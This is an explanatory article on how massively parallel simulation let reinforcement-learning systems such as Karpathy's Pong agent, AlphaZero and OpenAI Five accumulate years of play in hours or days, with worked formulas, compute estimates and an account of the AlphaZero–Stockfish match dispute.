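# Massively parallel simulation: how AlphaZero and OpenAI Five packed years of play into hours and days

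## Experience, wall-clock time and running many copies at once

Massively parallel simulation trains AI systems by running thousands of copies of a game, or of a simulated robot or road, at the same time and feeding the experience to a single learner. Researchers adopted it because reinforcement learning, the usual training method for game-playing programs, needs an enormous amount of practice. The best-known cases are AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, and OpenAI Five, a team of programs for the video game Dota 2, which played about 180 years of the game per day. Both figures combine an amount of practice with a length of time, and much of the confusion about how fast such programs learn comes from not separating the two.

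### Learning Pong by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting itself to earn more reward. The old video game Pong is simple enough to show every part of this process. Two players bat a ball across a screen with paddles, and whoever misses it loses the point. Karpathy (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Pong player with 130 lines of code.

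The game runs inside a simulator, software that computes the result of each action. The simulator gives the program the current picture as 100,800 numbers for the pixel colors, and the program returns "up" or "down". The simulator then moves the paddles and the ball and supplies the next picture with a reward of +1 if the ball got past the opponent, −1 if the program missed it, and 0 otherwise. One action and its result are called a step.

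The program chooses its actions using a neural network called the policy. A neural network can be thought of as a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and Karpathy's had about a million. It takes in the picture and outputs a probability of moving up, and the program then picks its move at random according to that probability. The parameters start out random, so the paddle jitters at first.

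A policy learns through updates, each of which adjusts its parameters once. In Karpathy's example, a policy plays 100 points of 200 steps each, or 20,000 steps in total, winning 12 points and losing 88. The update makes all 2,400 moves from the won points slightly more likely and all 17,600 moves from the lost points slightly less likely. Many of these adjustments are wrong, since a player can make several good moves and then lose the point on a bad one. But good moves appear in won points more often than bad moves do, so the errors average out over thousands of points. The experience used for one update is called a batch, and a bigger batch gives a more reliable average.

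In symbols, an update on a batch of N steps looks like this:

θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ A_i ∇log p(a_i | s_i)

Here θ stands for the parameters, s_i for the picture at step i, a_i for the move the program made there, and p for the probability the policy gave that move. The term ∇log p is the direction to change the parameters to make the move more likely. A_i is +1 if the program won the point and −1 if it lost, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change.

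Karpathy's program practiced against the computer player that comes with the game. In self-play, a program plays against itself or its earlier versions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes self-play methods as ones that teach themselves which examples to learn from. The opponent improves as the learner does, and no human opponent is needed, so practice can run as fast, and in as many games at once, as the hardware allows.

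### Three ways to measure speed

After about 200,000 points and 800 updates, Karpathy's program was slightly better than the computer player. Training took three nights on a laptop that he calls slow.

The program learned slowly in terms of experience, meaning the amount of play it went through. If a point lasts five to ten seconds at normal speed, 200,000 points come to somewhere between 12 and 23 days of nonstop play. Training took little computation, the work done by the hardware, since it needed only one laptop for three nights. The wall-clock time, meaning the time that passed outside the computer, was those same three nights, much less than the weeks of play the program went through.

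Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains per unit of experience, and people in this field who call an algorithm inefficient usually mean that it gains little. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tells researchers to report steps, wall-clock time and computing cost separately, because a method may use fewer steps and still take longer. One measure in the book is the point on the learning curve where a program first passes a chosen score. The horizontal axis can show this point in steps or in hours, and the program that reaches the score in fewer steps can be the one that takes more hours.

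Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, ran three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. PPO learns from the current policy's play and soon discards it. SAC stores old experience and trains on it repeatedly, while TD-MPC2 learns a model of how the simulated body moves and plans with that model. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally came out ahead when measured in steps, but PPO often came out ahead in hours because it collected its experience from 2,048 copies at once. On a task called finger-spin, PPO needed more steps than either of the others but reached high scores sooner.

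The comparison is a little unfair to the losing algorithms, SAC and TD-MPC2, because each ran with a single copy of the simulation. That is their standard setup, though researchers are now building versions of SAC that use thousands. The result therefore reflects the number of copies more than the algorithms themselves, which makes it a relevant test of the distinction between experience and wall-clock time.

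Learners can also use the same amount of experience but different amounts of computation. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares MR.Q and Newt with 10 million steps of experience each. Newt also trains a model of its world and uses it to generate imagined play, which takes extra computation. MR.Q doesn't generate imagined play, and it reached higher scores in fewer hours. Methods with a world model tend to need less experience, so a method that uses less of one resource often uses more of another.

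### The throughput formula

Throughput is the amount of experience generated per unit of wall-clock time. For a game with a natural speed, it is a multiplication:

throughput = number of copies × speed of each copy relative to real time

In one day, 1,000 copies of a game running at normal speed produce 1,000 days of play, or about 2.7 years. At half speed, they would produce 500 days. Ten copies running at a hundred times normal speed would also produce 1,000 days. Chess and other turn-based games have no normal speed, so researchers count games or steps per second instead.

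Wall-clock training time is the experience a learner needs divided by the throughput. A learner that needs 100 years of play would finish in about 37 days with 1,000 copies and in under four days with 10,000, provided it can use the play equally well in both cases. Adding copies shortens training but doesn't reduce the experience or computation needed, because around 36,500 copy-days of play must be simulated either way.

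In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that the game and the policy network run on the same graphics processor, a chip that does many similar calculations at once. This avoids slow data transfers between separate chips for the game and the network. Up to a million copies of Pong fit on one graphics processor, and Pong can run at more than 100 million steps per second when the simulator outputs the positions of the ball and paddles instead of drawing the picture.

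Training is much slower. With 8,192 copies and positions as input, 100 million steps take just under 17 minutes, or roughly 100,000 steps per second, about a thousandth of the peak rate for Pong. With images as input and 2,048 copies, they take just under an hour. The processor has to choose every action and compute every update as well as run the game, and running a game as simple as Pong is a small part of that work. Still, Karpathy's three nights came to something like 40 million steps, at 200 steps a point, which would take less than 25 minutes at the slower of these two rates.

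*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit in a system where a language model writes small video games and reinforcement learning programs train on them. Its versions of Atari games ran about 21 times as fast as the standard ones when nothing was learning from them, but only about 6 times as fast with a learner attached, because the learner could not keep up. The formula therefore gives the rate at which copies could supply experience, which is an upper limit on the rate at which a program learns from it.

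### What machines can share and what they cannot

Running many copies helps because the formula for an update contains a sum over steps, and each term depends on the play from one point and the current parameters. No point of Pong depends on another copy of the game, so a hundred machines can each play their own points, compute their share of the sum and send it in. The documentation for Ray, a software library for spreading programs over many machines, includes an adaptation of Karpathy's code that does this. Many workers play and compute at once, the program combines their results into one update, and every worker receives the new network for the next round.

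Training rounds have to happen in order. The second update starts from the parameters the first one produced, and it should use play from the improved policy, which does not exist until the first update is done. Steps within a single match also happen in order, since each starts from the position the last one left.

Karpathy's run made 800 updates, each from ten matches of a few dozen points. Suppose the three nights came to 30 hours, nearly all of it spent playing. Ten machines playing one match each would cut that to about three hours. An eleventh machine could only add a match to each batch. The larger batch would give a better-averaged update, but it would shorten training only if it reduced the number of updates needed. Larger batches often do this, up to a point. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding copies to ordinary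 PPO at first shortened training on two simulated robot tasks, and then the gains shrank.

### The complaint about data hunger

Simulation on this scale is needed because the learners require vastly more practice than people do. Karpathy was already making this complaint in May 2016, when programs that learned Atari games from raw pixels were still new. A person can start playing Pong after hearing one sentence about paddles and balls, but his program needed 200,000 points to become slightly better than a mediocre opponent. He attributed the difference to people's prior knowledge and reasoning. They know the goal, expect a ball to keep moving in the same direction, and can work out that missing it is bad without missing it hundreds of times. He also pointed out that if the screen's pixels were scrambled in some fixed way, a person would probably fail, while his program would be unaffected.

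The complaint still holds ten years later, and better measurements now support it. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared programs with 32 people who learned unfamiliar grid games without being told the rules. They write that deep reinforcement learning needed "orders of magnitude more experience". On a game named after Zelda, people took a median of 62 steps to win a level for the first time. DDQN, a descendant of the program that first reached human level on Atari, took 23,940, nearly 400 times as many.

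That game shows the widest gap. Averaged over all the games, people needed 73 steps and DDQN needed 4,657. The medians cover only levels that the player eventually won, and DDQN won 38% of the Zelda levels while people won 93%, so the medians understate DDQN's disadvantage. EfficientZero needed fewer steps, with a median of 386 on Zelda, but the researchers had first trained it on easier warm-up levels. When they counted the warm-up, it was about as far from the human pattern as DDQN.

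The complaint applies to programs that learn each game from scratch. Botos and colleagues also tested large language models that reason at length before they answer, with no training on these games. On the levels they won, the best of them needed about as many steps as people. Such models were already trained on a vast amount of text, much as a person comes to a new game with years of watching things move.

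Truong and colleagues gave 20 people 100 seconds on each of eight games, then measured how many steps a learning algorithm needed to match the average human score. PPO needed 1 million steps on a clone of Flappy Bird, and a different algorithm, IMPALA, needed 81 million on a game called coinrun. At the speeds the researchers report for a machine with four high-end graphics processors, 1 million steps take PPO about 15 seconds and 81 million take IMPALA about four minutes. On these two games, the algorithms needed far more experience than the people but roughly the same amount of time. Neither algorithm reached the human average on two of the eight games.

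## AlphaZero: 44 million chess games in nine hours

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a network of random parameters, saw no human games, and practiced far more than a person could in a lifetime. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that after nine hours of chess training AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a champion program that human experts had refined for years. AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, and DeepMind later applied the method to mathematical proofs in AlphaProof.

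### Learning from a search

Karpathy's Pong program learned only from who won each point. AlphaZero gets more precise feedback from each move, because it searches ahead before playing and then trains its network to predict the result of that search directly.

The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Both outputs are uninformative at the start of training, when the parameters are random.

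Before every move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. DeepMind calls each trip down the tree a simulation, and AlphaZero ran 800 of them per move during training. Each simulation selects moves for both sides in turn until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the estimate v to update the average value of every move that led there.

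At each branch, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result so far of simulations that took move a, and P(a) is the probability the network gives that move. N counts the simulations that have passed through this position, n(a) counts those that took move a, and C is a number close to 1.25. If 400 simulations have passed through a position, the network gives some move a probability of 10%, and no simulation has tried that move, the second part of the formula is about 2.5. Average results can differ by 2 at most, so the search tries the move soon. After ten visits the second part has shrunk to about 0.23, and the search keeps choosing the move only if its results are good.

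After the 800 simulations, the program counts how often they took each move from the current position. Each move's share of the total, written π, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, p, because the search can reveal that a tempting move loses a piece three turns later. To vary the training games, the program adds random noise to the network's guesses and, at least early in each game, picks moves at random in proportion to their shares.

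The game eventually ends in a win, a draw or a loss, which the rules score as z = +1, 0 or −1. Each position from the game is now a training example with two targets: the search's shares π and the final result z. An update changes the parameters θ to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the network's estimate of the result was from the actual result. The second, a sum over all the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares. The third is a small penalty on large parameters, which discourages the network from memorizing particular positions.

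In an invented example, a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and estimates the result at +0.2. The search puts 25%, 70% and 5% of its simulations on the three moves, and the player goes on to lose. The first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, and the second is about 1.09. An update raises the network's probability for the second move and lowers its estimate of the position. If the probabilities matched the search's shares exactly, the second term would drop to about 0.75, its minimum.

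Better guesses improve the next search by directing its 800 simulations to more promising moves, and the better search supplies better training targets. AlphaZero needs the simulator both to play the games and, inside every search, to work out what position each imagined move would lead to.

Nobody knew beforehand that this would work for chess. The best chess programs used alpha-beta search, which assumes that both sides always choose the line that scores best for them, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. Neural networks do misjudge positions. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so such errors tend to cancel out, but earlier chess programs that used it had been much weaker than the alpha-beta programs. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero at DeepMind, wrote in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on the chess programmers' forum TalkChess, that his team was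 unsure whether the method could cope with chess's sharp tactics until they tried it.

### One network, updated continually

After each round of AlphaGo Zero's training, the new network played a match against the best network so far, and replaced it in generating games only if it won at least 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this trial and instead continually updates a single network, generating new games with the latest version.

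The "latest" network was a copy made every 1,000 updates, according to the settings Lai posted in *Alphazero news*. In the chess run, that meant a new copy about every 46 seconds. The learner drew its training positions at random from the most recent million games, which took about 12 minutes to play at the run's average speed. The oldest positions therefore came from a network some 16,000 updates behind the current one. Researchers call this lag staleness. AlphaZero can tolerate a good deal of it because game results and search findings remain useful for training after the network has changed.

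Dropping the trial match created a risk that a bad update would produce bad games, which would lead to more bad updates. That does not seem to have happened. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), the *Science* version of the work, that all their independent training runs reached similar strength.

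### 5,000 chips to play and 64 to train

DeepMind ran AlphaZero on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural-network calculations. According to the 2017 account, DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to update the neural network.

The split is lopsided because of the search. A chip evaluates the network about 800 times to play one move, which produces one training position. A training chip learns from that position by evaluating the network once and then computing how to adjust each parameter, which takes perhaps a few times as much computation as the evaluation. Generating a position therefore takes hundreds of times more computation than learning from it.

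As with Pong, playing the games takes most of the computation, and many machines can share that work. Each playing chip needs only the rules and a recent copy of the network. The 64 training chips have to work together much more closely because they must combine their results at every update.

Within a search, each simulation depends on the visit counts from earlier simulations. This limits how fast a single game can go, but not how many games can run in parallel.

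### The nine hours in numbers

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, always with 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each. The table gives the figures, with the changed Go figures from 2018 in the last column. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the other rows, assuming all 5,000 chips played without interruption, one game per chip.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go (2017) | Go (2018) |
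|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Games played | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million | 140 million |
| Time per move | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Rival program passed | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after under 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours |
| Moves per game | 92 | 113 | 146 | 200 |
| Time to play the games on one chip | 5 years | 7 years | 19 years | 178 years |

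Elmo was the 2017 world champion among shogi programs. AlphaGo Lee was the version of DeepMind's earlier Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours, or about 1,360 games per second. At 40 milliseconds a move, one chip makes 25 moves a second and 5,000 chips make 125,000. Over nine hours that is about 4 billion moves, or about 92 per game. This counts each player's turn as a move, so 92 moves is a 46-move game by the usual chess count.

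That is a believable length for a chess game, which gives the estimate some support. AlphaZero's search speed in matches supports it too. On a machine with four TPUs, it examined 80,000 positions a second, which is 20,000 per chip, or exactly 800 in 40 milliseconds.

At this pace each chip finished a game about every 3.7 seconds. One chip alone would have needed a little over five years (5,000 times nine hours) to play the same 44 million games. McAllester, who teaches a course on deep learning, made a similar calculation for AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaZero Results* (2020) and found about eight years of thinking time in three days, or roughly a thousand games running in parallel.

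Unlike the games, the 700,000 updates ran one after another, at about 22 a second. They used 2.9 billion positions in total, and the chips had generated roughly 4 billion, so the learner trained on each position about 0.7 times on average. Some positions came up more than once, and many never did. With 10,000 playing chips, the updates would still have taken nine hours, unless the extra games had allowed DeepMind to use fewer updates. Larger batches stop saving many updates beyond a point that researchers call the critical batch size.

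### Why the Go figures changed

The 2018 paper repeats the 2017 version's training times and game counts for chess and shogi, but not for Go. Yamashita compared the two versions in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018* (2019), a post to a mailing list for Go programmers. In the 2018 version, Go training took 9.2 times as long and used 6.6 times as many games, with the same number of updates. He asked whether this was a typo.

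It was probably a new run. In the 2017 paper, all three games started with the same learning rate (the α in the Pong formula), but in the settings Lai posted, Go starts at a tenth of the rate used for chess and shogi. The writer and researcher gwern, commenting on the day's news in *AlphaZero*, likewise took the 2018 work to be the same program trained for longer to answer critics.

The 2018 paper also lists 16 training chips instead of 64, but that cannot explain the longer Go run. With a quarter of the chips, a 34-hour run would take at most 136 hours, which is less than six days. Chess took nine hours under either count, so the 16 looks more like a correction than a change of equipment.

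The bigger change was in the number of games behind each update, which rose from 30 to 200. A Go position remains valid when rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each position into eight. AlphaZero doesn't, because chess positions lack this symmetry, since pawns move in only one direction. Playing more games is one way to make up for the lost data, though Silver and colleagues don't give this as their reason for the longer run. They do present the Go result as evidence that a general method can match one that had eight times as much data from symmetry.

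With more games per update, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 74,000 updates instead of 165,000. I estimate this took about 14 million games instead of 5 million. It also took 30 hours instead of eight, because generating the games had become the slow part. AlphaZero's final strength hardly changed. It won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and 61% of their games in 2018.

### What happened in four hours

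Newspapers reported in December 2017 that AlphaZero had mastered chess in four hours. The figure comes from test games that successive versions of the network played during training, against each other and Stockfish 8, at one second a move. DeepMind used the results to calculate Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after 300,000 training updates, or about four hours.

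The match that made the news was separate, and AlphaZero played it with the network from the full nine hours of training. Silver and colleagues report no tournament-speed match for the four-hour version, which they measured only in fast games. It might well have won such a match, because AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish did from extra thinking time.

The headline is fair about wall-clock time but misleading about effort. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or about 2.3 years on one chip, and by then AlphaZero had played about 20 million games. Silver and colleagues compare the speed of a first-generation TPU at running networks to that of a Titan V, a high-end graphics card of the time. So an enthusiast with one such card would have needed years to generate the same games, and most university groups could not have come close to DeepMind's schedule.

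The four-hour figure also leaves out DeepMind's earlier work on AlphaGo Zero, which included tuning the search settings that AlphaZero reused. DeepMind didn't release the AlphaZero program. Lai wrote in *Alphazero news* that the code was too closely tied to Google's systems, and that the important part was the published algorithm, with its near-runnable pseudocode.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

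In the 2017 match AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none. Each program had one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with a one-gigabyte hash table, where it stores positions it has already examined to avoid re-examining them.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, thought the match conditions were odd. The fixed minute per move made Stockfish's rules for spending more time on critical moves useless. The version was a year old, and it ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, with a hash table far too small for that many. Others complained that Stockfish had no opening book, the stored library of good first moves that chess programs normally use.

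Some of the anger was misplaced. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* recalls an outcry over a hash table of 32 megabytes, but the 2017 paper lists one gigabyte. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer against something like his laptop, but this confuses training with playing. The 5,000 chips were used for training, and AlphaZero played the match on a single machine with four TPUs.

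Even so, four TPUs are a lot of computing power, and there is no agreed way to equalize the two sides. AlphaZero was built around TPUs, which Stockfish could not use.

DeepMind answered most of the criticism with a rematch, reported in the 2018 paper. The programs played 1,000 games, with three hours each per game and 15 extra seconds per move, and this time Stockfish could manage its own time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page, Stockfish had 44 threads, a 32-gigabyte hash table and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, gives the score as 574.5 to 425.5 and calls the evidence of AlphaZero's superiority conclusive.

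AlphaZero won the 2018 match clearly, but its lead fell to about 52 Elo points, from about 100 in 2017. The two matches differed in several ways, so the drop can't be attributed to any single setting, but it suggests that the critics were right to doubt the size of AlphaZero's lead, though not that it was the stronger engine. AlphaZero also won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

DeepMind then tested AlphaZero against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a Stockfish with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero beat both. Strangely, AlphaZero won about 18% of its games as Black against the version with the book, but only 2% to 4% against the versions without it. In *Alphazero news*, Lai guessed that the book made Stockfish repeat the same few lines, and that one of them may have been poor, but he added that he could well be wrong.

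The contest was closest when the games began from the opening positions of the 2016 computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 17 of those games, drew 75 and lost eight, according to Kai Laskos, who tests chess programs, in *Alphazero news*. Lai replied there that many of those openings put one side well ahead from the start, so the side with the better position tends to win, which obscures the difference between two strong programs.

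Laskos estimated that Stockfish 10, the newest version when the *Science* paper came out, would have done better than AlphaZero against Stockfish 8 from the same openings, but he was not confident that it would have beaten AlphaZero. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival program Komodo, expected that it would. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody could find out. Stockfish switched entirely to neural-network evaluation in 2023, and as of November 2026 it is the reigning computer chess champion and the strongest program that runs on ordinary processors.

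## OpenAI Five: 180 years of Dota 2 a day, from games run at half speed

In June 2018, six months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, OpenAI presented OpenAI Five. OpenAI (2018) reported that its programs played 180 years of Dota 2 against themselves every day. In April 2019 a later version beat the world champions.

Each of AlphaZero's chips finished a chess game in about four seconds. OpenAI ran Dota 2 at about half its normal speed, so a typical 45-minute match took an hour and a half. It reached 180 years of play a day entirely by running many matches at once.

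### A game too slow to search

Two teams of five play a match of Dota 2. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. The game computes 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five chooses an action on every fourth frame. That makes 7.5 actions per second and about 20,000 per match, compared with about 92 moves in an AlphaZero chess game.

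Unlike chess players, who see the whole board, a Dota 2 team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. The policy therefore needs a memory, which it gets from an LSTM, a type of network layer that passes information from one step to the next. Five copies of the policy with identical parameters control the five heroes, and an input marks which hero each copy is playing. The final version had about 159 million parameters.

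OpenAI Five does not search ahead as AlphaZero does. Dota 2's code takes milliseconds to compute a frame, while a chess engine needs only nanoseconds to work out the result of a move. Even at one millisecond a frame, simulating 800 steps of four frames each would take more than three seconds, to choose one action covering 0.13 seconds of play.

So the network picks each action directly and has to learn from the results which actions were good. The final result of a match gives very little information about any one of 20,000 steps, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for events that players generally agree are good or bad. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists a reward of 5 for winning, −1 for a hero's death and 0.006 for each unit of gold. The system subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each hero's total, so a gain for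 one side is always a loss for the other. In a small test that rewarded only winning and losing, the program still learned to beat a simple scripted opponent, but it needed much more experience.

### From the game to the learner and back

A piece of experience begins on a CPU, a general-purpose processor that runs the game engine. Every fourth frame, the CPU sends the state of the match to a graphics processor, or GPU, as about 16,000 numbers per hero. A single match would not keep a GPU busy, so the GPU collects these requests in groups of about 60, runs the policy on each group at once and returns the actions.

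While the GPU chooses an action, the game computes the next four frames, so the action takes effect one step late. This slows the heroes' reactions a little but keeps both processors working.

After 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play, the CPU sends that fragment of the match to an optimizer GPU, which stores it in a buffer as 16 samples of 16 consecutive steps each. For every update, each optimizer GPU draws 120 samples at random from its own buffer and computes an adjustment to the parameters. The GPUs then average their adjustments and all apply the result. With 512 optimizer GPUs, the batch is 120 × 16 × 512, or 983,040 steps.

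After every 32 updates, the optimizers send the parameters to a central store as a new version of the policy. The GPUs that compute actions fetch the newest version about once a minute, so the policy improves several times during a single match.

In 80% of matches the latest policy plays itself, and in the other 20% it plays an older version. A policy that only ever faces its latest self can forget how to beat strategies it no longer meets. To choose among N older versions, the system gives each one a quality score q and picks it with a probability p proportional to e^q. When the current policy beats an older version, that version's score changes as follows:

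q_new = q − 0.01 / (N × p)

The score stays the same if the older version wins. Weak opponents gradually disappear from the schedule, and dividing by p keeps a version's score from dropping merely because it plays often.

Extra copies are useful only if their matches differ, so OpenAI also randomized the heroes, their items and their starting strength. Randomization also helped the policy learn to fight Roshan, a powerful monster on the map. Early policies always lost to Roshan and learned to stay away. OpenAI therefore gave it a random amount of health in each training match, sometimes almost none, so that the policy could discover that killing it was worthwhile.

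The table shows how many machines this took. The first column describes the system OpenAI presented in June 2018, and the second describes the training run that started at the end of that month and produced the version that beat the champions. Rerun was a later run, which OpenAI started from scratch after that win.

| | June 2018 system | Full run, 2018–2019 | Rerun, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs running games | 128,000 cores | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
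| GPUs choosing actions | not listed separately | 500 to 1,440 | 512 |
| Optimizer GPUs | 256 | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| Steps per batch | 1,048,576 | 983,040 to 3,145,728 | 983,040 |

### Why slower games gave more play

Berner and colleagues ran matches at about half speed because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many. For example, if a group of machines could run 1,000 matches at normal speed or 2,100 at half speed, the slower setting would produce 1,050 days of play per day instead of 1,000. Berner and colleagues don't explain why halving the speed more than doubled the number of matches. Probably a match at full speed sometimes leaves its CPU idle while it waits for an action, and running more matches per machine uses that idle time.

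Running matches more slowly does not harm learning, because the policy learns from a sequence of game steps, regardless of how long each step takes to run. If a GPU is late with an action, the game engine waits for it.

The games ran at half speed because Dota 2's code is slow and every step also needs a call to a large neural network. Many people assumed they ran faster than real time. PCGamesInsider.biz described them as running "at a vastly accelerated rate", and gwern wrote in a 2018 forum discussion that matches without graphics could run much faster than real time. That was a reasonable guess, since game engines often can run faster when they don't have to draw a picture.

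Two rough estimates show that the half-speed figure fits the published 180 years a day. The first assumes that each of the 128,000 CPU cores ran one match at half speed, which would produce 64,000 days of play per day, or about 175 years.

The second estimate starts from the optimizers, which processed about one batch of 1,048,576 steps every second. Each step covers one team, and a team takes 7.5 steps per second of play, so a batch contains about 140,000 seconds of one team's play. Each match has two teams, so the optimizers processed about 70,000 seconds of match time per second of real time. That is 70,000 days of matches per day, or about 190 years.

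The first estimate assumes that the 2018 system ran at the half speed reported for the final system. The second assumes that the optimizers used each step once on average and learned from both teams, although in matches against an older version probably only one team's play was useful. Still, both estimates are within about 6% of the published figure. At half speed, playing 180 years a day requires running about 130,000 matches at the same time.

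The rate rose later. OpenAI (2019) gives an average of 250 years a day and a total of about 45,000 years. That average covers only the 180 days when the system was training, and over the full ten months it would be about 150 years a day. At half speed, 250 years a day needs about 182,500 matches at once, which is more than the largest number of CPUs the run used. Some CPUs may have run more than one match, or some matches may have run faster than half speed.

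Two other figures from 2018 describe the same training. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) gives 900 years a day, which counts the five heroes on a team separately. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and technology chief, told PCGamesInsider.biz that the programs went through 100 lifetimes of experience a day, based on the 20,000 hours of practice he said a professional needs. By that measure, 180 years is about 79 lifetimes, so Brockman was rounding up.

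### The cost of old experience

OpenAI Five learned with PPO, which relies on fresh play from the current policy. An update in PPO increases the average of this quantity over the batch:

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

A is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a second output of the network that predicts future reward, much like the estimate v in AlphaZero. The ratio r is the probability the current policy gives the action, divided by the probability it had when the program played it. The clip function limits r to between 0.8 and 1.2.

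Suppose the policy chose an action with a probability of 10% and the action turned out well. Updates will raise the probability, but once it passes 12%, this experience stops pushing it higher. The limit exists because the experience shows how the game goes under the old policy, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

If the experience is already old when it reaches the learner, r can be far from 1 before the first update. OpenAI's machines originally played a whole match with one version of the policy before sending in the data. A match could take up to two hours, so the data was sometimes several hours old and thousands of updates behind. Berner and colleagues write that updates computed from it were "often useless or destructive".

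To solve this, OpenAI Five split each match into 256-step fragments. At half speed, a CPU finishes a fragment about once a minute, sends it off for training and continues the same match with newer parameters. Most fragments end before anyone has won, so the learner uses the network's prediction of future reward in place of the rest of the match. This has little effect on training because the advantage of an action depends mostly on the steps right after it. The weight on later steps shrinks by about 5% per step and is below 1% after 100 steps.

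Berner and colleagues measured the effect of stale data by making CPUs hold finished fragments in a queue before sending them. Training slowed markedly when the data was about eight versions old, which is 256 updates, or several minutes in a project that lasted months. AlphaZero tolerated far older positions because it learned from game results and search findings, while PPO learns from how well an old policy's choices worked out for that policy.

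The final system aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1 version. Making everything wait for fresh data would have eliminated staleness, but a comparison run that did this learned only about as much per update as the usual design and took nearly three times as long to reach the same skill.

In the 2018 forum discussion, gwern suspected that stale data was hurting the system and that correcting for it would help. The tests support the suspicion that stale data was harmful, and Berner and colleagues suggest corrections as future work.

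### The cost of using experience twice

An optimizer that runs short of new data can train again on data it already has. Sample reuse measures how often this happens:

sample reuse = steps the optimizers use per second / steps the games produce per second

Berner and colleagues varied the number of machines playing the game while keeping the optimizers the same. When the optimizers used each sample of play 2 to 3 times on average, training was about half as fast. With an eighth of the usual machines, the measured average was about 6.3 uses, and the policy stopped improving at a rating below 75. On the project's scale, random play rates 0, a simple scripted program that can beat beginners rates about 105, and the version that beat the champions rated 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger player wins 80% of the time.

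Doubling the number of machines playing the game brought the reuse down to 0.57, and this run did slightly better than the one with a reuse of 1, even though nearly half the data went to waste. This may be because the optimizers draw samples at random, so a reuse of 1 is only an average. By a standard approximation for random draws, about 37% of samples are never used at a reuse of 1, and about 26% are used more than once. At 0.57, only about 11% are used more than once.

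Each test covered about the first week of training at an eighth of Rerun's scale, with a single run per setting, so the penalties could differ for a policy near champion level. Changing the number of game machines also changes how many matches run at once, so part of the slowdown at high reuse may come from less varied play rather than repetition.

Even so, the results explain why OpenAI needed so many CPUs. Training more on the same matches couldn't make up for a shortage of new ones. Berner and colleagues take this as a sign of how sample-inefficient their algorithm is, since it cannot learn more from an experience after a couple of updates.

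### What the machines cost

The optimizer GPUs, the GPUs choosing actions, and the CPUs running games each accounted for about 30% of the cost of the full run. The remaining 10% went to overhead, such as the central store and the machines that tested new versions. AlphaZero's split was far more uneven because its search evaluated the network many times per move, while OpenAI Five evaluated it only once per hero per step.

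A Google employee, whose company's cloud service OpenAI was using, estimated the cost of renting the June 2018 system in a comment that gwern quotes. The 256 GPUs would rent for less than $400 an hour and the 128,000 CPU cores for $1,280, and with some supporting GPUs the total might reach $2,500 an hour. At 180 years of play a day, that is about $330 per year of Dota 2, or four cents per hour of play. Gwern estimates that a 19-day run would cost about $1.1 million, not counting failed runs and smaller experiments.

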